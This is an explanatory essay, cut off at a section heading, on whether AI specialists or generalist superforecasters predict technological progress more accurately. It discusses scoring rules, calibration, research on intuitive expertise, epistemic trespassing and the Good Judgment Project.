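# Do specialists in a technology forecast its progress better than other experts?

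## Who is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how widely people will use it by some date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that policymakers routinely consult people who build or study a technology when it is new and the uncertainty is high. Forecasting tournaments have also identified people who have no special training in a subject but still forecast it well. When the two groups disagree about artificial intelligence, anyone using their forecasts has to decide whose to give more weight, and this choice matters most for distant forecasts, which nobody can check yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats knowing which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting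 longer-range forecasts.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions to domain experts and to superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. OpenAI researchers describe one of the successful systems, an experimental model that worked through hours-long proofs without external aids, in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

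The experts were closer, but a single question shows very little about who forecasts better. Suppose the real chance, given everything anyone could have known in 2022, was 5%. Then 2.3% was the better estimate, because it was off by 2.7 percentage points and the experts' was off by 3.6, but one time in twenty the outcome would still make it look worse. On another question in the same tournament, the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. A fair comparison needs many questions, a rule for scoring them and, before either, a clear idea of who belongs in which group.

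### The groups

A domain expert is someone whose training or work is in the technology or field that the question is about, so a virologist is a domain expert on vaccines but a specialist from another field on language models. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues launched in June 2025, has 339 "experts", including highly cited machine-learning scientists, technical staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. The economists are outsiders on a question about an AI system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), but they may have more relevant expertise than the computer scientists on a question about the share of work hours that AI will assist.

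Generalist forecasters make predictions on many subjects without specialist training in them. Researchers have tested superforecasters more than any other kind. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. LEAP includes 60 of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The tournament and the site both deal mainly with geopolitics, so superforecasters earned the title on questions about elections and wars, with few if any about technology.

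Superforecasters are selected for their past forecasting scores, while domain experts are selected for their publications and jobs. If superforecasters do better in a study that compares the two, the reason may be a selection effect, a difference caused by how each group was chosen rather than by what its members know about the subject. AI researchers chosen by the same top-2% rule might forecast a good deal better than AI researchers in general.

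The literature's terms for forecasters can be confusing. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two sides of the XPT "specialists" and "generalists", which is clear enough. But the "expert forecasters" in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) are ten people whom the forecasting platform Metaculus hired for their good past results, not for training in the subjects of the questions.

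The public and baseline forecasts also serve as minimum standards for comparison. The public means respondents who were not recruited for their expertise or forecasting record. A baseline forecast follows a mechanical rule, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". Baselines help show whether forecasters are accurate because they are skilled or because the questions are easy. In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

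Some people could be counted as both domain experts and superforecasters. Eli Lifland co-created TextAttack, a software framework for building inputs that cause language models to make mistakes, and the database entry *Eli Lifland* lists at least seven computer-science papers from 2020 and 2021. Lifland also ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit where Lifland works. Molly Hickman, a co-author of the XPT paper, is a computer scientist by training and ranked fifth on the same leaderboard, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Molly Hickman*. If a study counts such people as experts, the experts' average accuracy rises for reasons that may have little to do with knowing machine learning. If it counts them as superforecasters, the generalist group includes people with technical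 training. With a few dozen people in each group, classifying a handful of them differently could change the result.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability that an event will happen by a stated date, and if a stranger could check the outcome using a source named in advance. "AI will soon be very good at mathematics" is too vague to turn out wrong. By contrast, the question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction market Manifold, set specific conditions. The AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems under the human contestants' time limits, working in either ordinary mathematical prose or a formal language. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest's end. A question is resolved once its outcome is known, and only forecasts on resolved questions can be scored.

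Small differences in wording can change whether a forecast counts as correct. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers nearly the same achievement but counts only open-source systems, so a gold-medal score by a closed system such as OpenAI's does not settle it. Forecasters there have put the date at August 2026, more than a year after the July 2025 result.

Resolved questions are also unrepresentative. Of the 172 questions in the XPT, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and those were the short-range ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the longest-range questions as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Timing can also bias a comparison, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time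 before the deadline but "no" only once it has passed. Scoring only the questions resolved so far therefore tends to favor forecasters who expected fast progress.

### Two scoring rules

The most common score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. For a yes/no question, with p the stated probability and y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the modern version is

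Brier score = (p − y)²

averaged over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so its values run from 0 to 2, exactly double the modern ones.)

The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

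Lower scores are again better, but there is no upper limit. The scores below are for the Olympiad question under both rules, for the outcome that occurred and the one that did not.

| Forecast | Brier, AI wins gold | Brier, no gold | Log, AI wins gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
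| Coin flip, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The experts scored better than the superforecasters, but both scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been better than the experts' by less than 0.01. A few surprises like this can outweigh dozens of expected outcomes in a group's average score.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting an honest probability. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside the other two, lacks this property. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but claiming the event is certain reduces the expected distance to 0.30. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecast has an expected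 score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30.

Two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Suppose Ann gives two events probabilities of 2% and 90%, Ben gives them 10% and 55%, and both events happen. Ann has the better average Brier score (0.485 against 0.506), but Ben has the better average log score (1.45 against 2.01), because the log score heavily penalizes near-certainty in the wrong direction. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, so a forecaster's ranking may depend slightly on the website.

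For quantities such as a price or a benchmark score, forecasters can give a range of values with probabilities attached. The continuous ranked probability score for such a forecast is the sum, over every possible threshold, of the Brier scores for "the value will be at or below this threshold". If the forecast is a single number with no spread, the score is the distance between that number and the true value, which was 3.00 for the superforecasters' hydrogen price and 4.00 for the experts'.

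### Calibration, skill and fair comparison

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If it rains on 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. This is a different talent from separating likely events from unlikely ones. Consider ten days, three of them rainy, and three forecasters:

- One says 30% every day. The calibration is perfect, the forecasts do nothing to tell wet days from dry ones, and the Brier score is 0.21.
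- Another says 60% on five days, of which three are wet, and 0% on the five others, all dry. This forecaster is calibrated as well, and the score falls to 0.12.
- The last says 70% on each wet day and 30% on each dry day. The calibration is poor, since the "70%" days were always wet and the "30%" days never were, yet the score is 0.09, the best of the lot.

Brier had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not prove that forecasts are useful. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as forecasts that are as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness alone is not enough, because a forecast can be concentrated on the wrong outcome.

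Baselines enter through the skill score, which measures how much of the distance from the baseline to perfection a forecaster has covered:

Skill = (baseline score − forecaster's score) / (baseline score − perfect score)

In Brier's own example, also with three rainy occasions out of ten, the real forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. The baseline, a constant forecast of 30%, would have scored 0.42. The skill is (0.42 − 0.19) / 0.42, or about 0.55. A skill of zero means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse.

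Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of questions, a condition people often break. Otherwise, a forecaster can score better just by answering easier questions. The choice of average also matters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.0225 for its hired forecasters, far better than the 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 model. But 0.0225 is the forecasters' median over 157 questions, while "Brier score" ordinarily refers to the mean, which was 0.1573. If o3's figure is a mean, the model had the better average score, though even that comparison would be unreliable because the humans answered only a subset of the questions.

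### Three meanings of "better"

Even with one set of questions and one scoring rule, "specialists forecast better than generalists" can mean that the typical specialist is more accurate, that the specialists' median forecast is more accurate, or that specialists know something the others lack. These can come apart. Take three events, all of which happened, and three people in each group (the numbers are invented):

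| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three generalists | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Specialist A | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Specialist B | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Specialist C | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Generalists' median | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Specialists' median | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |

In this example, a generalist is the better choice for someone who can consult only one person, but the specialists are better for someone who can poll the whole group, because their large errors fall on different events and the median removes them. If all three specialists had made a large error on the same event, the median would have kept it. Pooling also improved real forecasts in the XPT, where medians were more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The difference between individual and group accuracy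 also affects what counts as matching a superforecaster. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies define "superforecaster-level" by a group's combined forecast, which is harder to match than the accuracy of a typical member.

A group can also do worse on both counts and still be worth consulting. Suppose four events all happen. Every generalist gave them 80%, 80%, 80% and 10%, for a Brier score of 0.23. Every specialist gave them 40%, 40%, 40% and 90%, for a worse score of 0.27. The average of the two groups' forecasts is 60%, 60%, 60% and 50%, which scores 0.18, better than either group alone. Adding more generalists would not have improved the generalists' score, because they all gave the same forecasts. To test for this advantage, researchers have to add specialists to a pool of generalists and see whether the combined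 forecast improves more than it would with the same number of extra generalists.

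## What a specialist's training covers

People usually ask AI researchers about the future of AI because researchers know more about AI than anyone else does. A critic can accept that and still doubt the forecasts, because knowing a subject does not make someone good at every task within it. The scope of a person's training is the set of tasks that education and practice have made that person good at. For a machine-learning researcher it includes designing models, running experiments and interpreting the results. According to the scope-of-training argument, it does not include forecasting how fast the field will move:

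1. People acquire skilled judgment by practicing a task that has regular patterns and gives prompt feedback.
2. Building a technology is a different task from predicting its pace.
3. Specialists seldom get scored feedback on forecasts that look several years ahead.
4. So their training gives them no special skill at such forecasts.

Even if the conclusion is right and specialists have no special forecasting skill, they could still forecast better than other people because they start with better information. The argument also holds only if such practice is the only source of skilled judgment, which is a strong form of the first premise. A well-tested theory is another possible source, though AI researchers have none as exact as those in astronomy. Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse a century ahead without having practiced century-long forecasts, because the same laws govern next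 year's eclipses, which they can check.

### Practice, patterns and feedback

By the early 1990s, psychologists disagreed about how competent experts are. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and thought poorly of their judgment. Cognitive scientists mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists, and were more impressed. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the disagreement to the tasks these experts performed. Experts tend to do well when their subject matter does not change, similar problems recur and feedback is available. The review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because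 they were good at some parts of their jobs and not at others.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to a similar view from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

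- The environment must have high validity, meaning "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events" or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions.
- People must have an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

A task with uncertain outcomes can still have high validity. In poker, for example, any single bet can lose, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones. The two conditions are also connected. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

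The table compares five tasks on these conditions. The chess figures come from Kahneman and Klein, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Task | Patterns to learn | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Strong, under fixed rules | About 10,000 hours for a master, who learns 50,000 to 100,000 patterns | Within the game, and clear |
| Forecasting tomorrow's temperature | Strong | Every working day | Next day, and clear |
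| Forecasting hail | Weaker | Occasional | Soon, but on few cases |
| Predicting which of two AI methods will score higher | Moderate | Perhaps dozens of cases a year | Days to weeks, and fairly clear |
| Predicting AI progress five years ahead | Disputed | A few cases in a career | After five years, and often ambiguous |

Chess masters meet both conditions. Weather forecasters meet them for some of their work. Kahneman and Klein report that forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall more successfully than hail. They call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule in most professions. AI researchers' expertise is probably fractionated too, with multi-year forecasts among the tasks they practice less.

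This evidence does not fully support the first premise, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, by which they meant judgments made without deliberate reasoning. A researcher who gives an offhand date for human-level AI is relying on intuition, unlike one who spends a week modeling chip supply and training costs. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore give more reason to doubt quick survey answers than worked-out forecasts.

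### From building to predicting

Kahneman and Klein give an example from finance that resembles the second premise. Financial analysts may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially, but this does not make them skilled at judging whether its stock is underpriced, which also depends on what other investors already know. Similarly, a researcher may be good at judging whether a training method will work but have no particular skill at estimating when AI will handle most customer-service calls. That timing also depends on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganize.

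Building a technology does involve some prediction, though. Researchers have to choose which projects to start, and a laboratory that orders chips two years in advance is predicting what it will be able to do with them. The second premise is therefore more convincing for a ten-year forecast about society than for a one-year forecast about a model's abilities.

The third premise depends partly on how many outcomes a forecaster can see. Someone who makes one five-year forecast at a time over a 40-year career will see eight. Making many forecasts at once helps less than it seems to, because a single surprise, such as an investment boom, can make them all wrong. Often nobody checks forecasts against outcomes. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked as coming breakthroughs. After 10 to 15 years, only four had passed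 $10 billion in sales. The paper suggests that one reason may be the long delay, which kept the forecasters from getting feedback. A magazine's picks are weak evidence about scientists, and the sales threshold is demanding, but the delay would affect anyone who forecasts over such periods.

Superforecasters have had little feedback on long-range technology forecasts either, because most of the questions they are scored on resolve much sooner. If the argument is sound, it removes one reason to trust specialists on distant questions but gives no reason to trust generalists instead.

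It is also possible that nobody can forecast a technology's progress well. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as an environment with almost no validity, partly because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Technology may be more regular than politics. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts judged that AI shares several features with fields in which experts predict badly, but it had not studied the matter in depth. It also noted that experts predict some things very well, including the outcomes of chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle.

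### Information without forecasting skill

The main objection to the argument is that forecasting takes information as well as skill, and specialists have more information. They know what other laboratories are building, which obstacles are fundamental, and which could be removed with a few months of engineering. They also know what a benchmark measures. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the official answers to five of them are wrong. A forecaster who only extrapolates from past scores will expect models to reach 100%, while someone who has worked through the problems will expect them to stall near 95%.

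According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at forecasting costs directly, especially for new technologies, but they can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing. In that study, Sievert and colleagues used those ratings to estimate each technology's experience rate, the percentage by which its cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The specialists supplied technical judgments, and a statistical model based on past technologies turned them into a forecast. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Because the costs of these technologies were already known, this check does not show how well the method will do on new ones.

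Technical understanding may also help people adapt when conditions change. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which schoolboys shot at a target under water. Some first learned how water bends light, which makes the target appear to be somewhere it is not. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. An AI researcher who understands why a trend has held might likewise notice sooner that it is about to break. But the boys still needed several shots to adjust, and they saw immediately whether each one had hit.

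### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI researchers get quick feedback on one kind of forecast, which is how their own experiments will turn out. They usually have a view before running an experiment, and within days or weeks they learn whether they were right. If their training includes any skill at prediction, it should show in these forecasts.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. For each question, the specialists read about two competing methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers. The 45 pairs of methods covered five topics, with five specialists assigned to each topic. The specialists had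 written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on their assigned topic.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system trained on past results | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin flip. The figure for the best specialists is too high, because Wen and colleagues chose them using their scores on these same questions, and the best of five people flipping coins would also beat 50%. The specialists also didn't agree with one another much. An average specialist sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but each of five people flipping coins would do so about 69% of the time, since each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematically complex methods that did not work often misled the specialists.

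The AI system's results bear on the first premise. Before any special training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 51% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, even though it had read a great deal of AI research. Other leading models also performed at chance, even when they could look up relevant papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with the correct answers attached, and its accuracy rose to 77%. So the task has patterns that a forecaster can learn, and GPT-4.1 learned them from these examples rather than from its earlier reading. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on a separate dataset, where small trained models matched or beat much larger untrained ones.

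Human researchers cannot practice on that scale. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. At that rate, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year could complete about 19 such projects a year and would need about three centuries to complete 6,000. Many experiments are much smaller, and researchers also learn from other people's papers. But a paper presents the idea and the result together, so readers rarely commit to a prediction before seeing the result.

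The specialists may still have a modest ability that the test was too small to detect. Someone guessing at random on its 45 questions would get between 16 and 29 right about 19 times out of 20. (The AI system's 29 is at the edge of that range, though its score on the full test is far outside what guessing would produce.) The questions also came from what Wen and colleagues call a challenging subset. The specialists spent nine minutes on each, reading summaries of other people's methods, whereas researchers planning their own projects know many more details and can run small trials first.

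Results from neuroscience are somewhat more favorable to specialists. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) also found that AI models predicted experimental outcomes better than human experts did, but the experts were right more often when they felt confident, which suggests they had some sense of what they knew. However, the task was different. According to Wen and colleagues, participants had to tell a real research abstract from a copy with altered results, and a small trained model can do this with more than 80% accuracy.

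Even if specialists predicted the results of experiments well, that would not show that they can forecast progress several years ahead, because skill at one task often doesn't carry over to similar ones. The objection also depends on specialists being good at predicting experiments, and the best direct test in AI found no sign that they are.

### Questions that belong to several fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) examines what happens when experts judge matters outside their own field. One example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, a use that medical studies did not support. Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more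 than one field.

The question of when AI will do half of all office work is hybridized, meaning that it takes evidence and skills from more than one field to answer. A computer scientist may lack evidence about labor markets, and perhaps the skill of turning evidence into probabilities, while a superforecaster may have that skill but lack the technical evidence. By Ballantyne's standard, both are trespassing when they answer the question, as is an economist who knows little about AI.

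Ballantyne considers three ways trespassers might defend a confident opinion on a question outside their field: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, their own evidence settles the question, or their skills transfer. An AI researcher using the last defense might argue that years of solving technical problems teach people to reason well about anything. Ballantyne thinks all three defenses are seldom available, and that even people whose skills do transfer may lack the other field's evidence. He objects only to holding confident views on questions outside one's field, not to investigating them. A specialist's forecast that some social change has a 55% chance of happening by 2035 is therefore easier to defend than a forecast of 99%.

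Levy and Varley are more permissive. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. A generalist forecaster must therefore work out which specialists to take seriously on which part of a question.

In a 2021 pilot study in PNAS, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan tried to improve experts' forecasts of technologies' cost and performance. Earlier reviews had found that such forecasts were often inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the stated ranges too often. They proposed combining, over several rounds, the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In the pilot, some forecasters were briefed on policy, economic and social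 factors that might affect a technology's future, and others received no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges than the others.

This is what one would expect if technical forecasters normally overlook uncertainty that comes from outside their field. But hearing about almost any list of complications might make people less sure of themselves, and wider ranges are not necessarily better. Anyone can capture the true value by giving an absurdly wide range. A proper score for a 90% range therefore charges for width as well as for misses:

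Score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster expects a battery to cost between $80 and $100, and another, after a briefing, says between $60 and $140. If the price turns out to be $90, the narrow range scores 20 and the wide one 80. If it is $110, the narrow range scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 and the wide one 80. If those were the only two possible prices, the wide range would have the better expected score when the chance of $110 was above 30%. The pilot's finding is only about the width of the ranges. The experts' history of overconfidence makes an improvement in accuracy plausible, but researchers would have to compare both groups' ranges with what eventually happened to find out.

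### How an outsider can judge specialists

A policymaker who cannot evaluate the technical arguments still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) analyzes this problem for laypeople faced with experts who disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. By that definition, people can be experts on how language models work without being experts on what those models will do in 2035. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman concentrates on judging the experts because laypeople have less training and are therefore at a disadvantage when they try to settle the issue themselves.

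Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by qualified people, signs of bias, and past track records. Credentials are easy to check but are weak evidence of forecasting ability. A doctorate in machine learning shows that established researchers considered someone competent in the field's methods, which do not normally include forecasting its progress.

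Agreement among experts can be misleading when they have influenced one another. Let H be the claim that some breakthrough will arrive by 2030, and suppose researchers X and Y both believe it. In Goldman's analysis, the strength of this evidence is the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

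If a second researcher is equally likely to agree with the first whether or not a breakthrough is coming, that agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a policymaker initially gives the breakthrough a 20% chance, and each researcher is twice as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it is not. One researcher's prediction raises the chance to 33%. Five independent predictions raise it to 89%, but if four of the five researchers just follow the first, it stays at 33%. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so agreement among a large majority of them may be much weaker evidence than the size of the majority suggests.

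Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. An ordinary person in 2001 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Laypeople can therefore check experts' past predictions without understanding how the experts made them. Anyone can now check an AI researcher's 2022 predictions about 2025, but not the same researcher's predictions about 2050. A policymaker who relies on the short-range record to judge the distant forecast has to assume that the same skill covers both. A well-tested theory supports that assumption for eclipses, but nobody has been able to test the assumption for AI yet. Relying on a superforecaster's record also requires assuming that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to technology.

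## General forecasting skill

General forecasting skill is accuracy that persists across unrelated subjects. Someone with this skill who forecast last year's elections well is likely to forecast next year's oil prices well too. Anyone who consults a superforecaster about technology is relying on this skill. Researchers have good evidence that some people have it, but much less evidence that these people forecast better than specialists. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for every study that compared the two groups and were surprised by how few there were.

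### Telling skill from luck and knowledge

*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) puts the correlation between people's forecasting accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. Someone who finishes two standard deviations above average can therefore expect to finish about 1.3 above it the following year (2 × 0.65), so roughly a third of the original lead was luck. If everyone had answered by flipping coins, the top scorers could expect to be only average the following year.

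A small lead may be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time.

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, be more open-minded and know more about politics. They also tended to take longer over their forecasts and revise them more often. Some of these advantages should help on any subject, but knowing more about politics will not help much with a question about computer chips.

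Leech mentions a skeptical view from the researcher David Manheim, who reduces superforecasting to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring about the result. Many AI researchers already have the first of these, so if Manheim is right, a researcher who took forecasting seriously might soon match a good generalist. Leech and Yagudin give a 33% chance to a similar idea, that expertise, basic forecasting training and regular practice are enough to equal the best forecasters.

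### Tetlock's experts and "dilettantes"

The modern debate began with political experts. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). They could not all be right, so he began asking experts for forecasts precise enough to score.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of about two decades of this work. Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts did about as well as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were less accurate than simple statistical rules, including one that just continued the recent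 trend.

Specialists in a region or topic were no more accurate on it than the people Tetlock called "dilettantes". Leech checked Tetlock's book and found that the dilettantes in the main experiment were also PhD-level experts, but working outside their area. An expert on Russia, for example, might have been a dilettante on Canada. Readers often take the dilettantes to be ordinary people who follow the news, which is how Kahneman and Klein described them. Tetlock also tested undergraduates, and both groups of experts beat them by a wide margin.

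In the book, professionals forecast better than undergraduates, so political knowledge seems to help a good deal at first. But specialists only tied with dilettantes, which suggests that the last few years of specialization add little. For AI, the closest equivalent to a dilettante would be a computer scientist from another branch of the field. A superforecaster who has never trained a model might be closer to the undergraduates in technical knowledge, though with far more forecasting practice.

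The experts' style of reasoning predicted their accuracy better than their specialty did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas and doubt their own conclusions more readily. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but less accurate than the best statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away whatever did not fit their theory.

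Tetlock's foxes were experts too, although people sometimes cite this contrast as evidence against specialists. An AI researcher can be a fox, and a generalist who applies one favorite base rate to everything is a hedgehog. The finding is also a correlation, because Tetlock could not assign people a style of thinking, and foxes may have been more accurate for some other reason.

### The Good Judgment Project

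Tetlock's study had measured how well people forecast, and the Good Judgment Project, which he led with Barbara Mellers, tried to improve their forecasts. In 2011 the intelligence research agency IARPA started a four-year tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and won. It was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other teams, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

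*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes three ways of improving forecasts that the project tested. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. After each year, they also put the most accurate 2% together in elite teams. The first 60 of these "superforecasters" formed five teams of 12.

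The training took less than an hour. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, set out the version that went by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first half covers general habits:

- finding a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that can supply a base rate
- looking for the right information
- adjusting the forecast as news arrives
- using simple models, and averaging when several estimates are available
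- reviewing past forecasts to learn from the errors
- spending effort on the questions where it will make a difference

To forecast whether a president will fall within a year, a trained forecaster might first ask how often presidents in similar trouble have fallen, and only then look at the details of the case. The second half of the acronym is mostly about politics. Forecasters who follow it consider who holds power, how institutions normally behave, what other perspectives there are and what accidents could change the outcome.

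| Change | How the project tested it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training of under an hour | Random assignment | Brier scores 6% to 11% better |
| Working in a team | Random assignment | About 23% better in the first year |
| Joining an elite team after finishing in the top 2% | No random assignment | About 50% better than the same people's previous year |

The training figure comes from Chang and colleagues, and the others from Tetlock and Gardner. The figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together. A 10% improvement in the Brier score is modest. It lowers a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is about the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is 72% sure of each answer and one who is 76% sure.

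The effect of selection is the hardest to isolate because superforecasters, who had already shown that they were good, then got capable teammates, a flattering title and another year of practice. Without a control group of equally accurate people who kept working alone, nobody can tell how much of the 50% improvement came from each cause. The overall improvement was clearly large. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

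All of these comparisons are between groups of volunteers. They show that training, teams and selection produce better forecasters, but not how those forecasters compare with specialists.

### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

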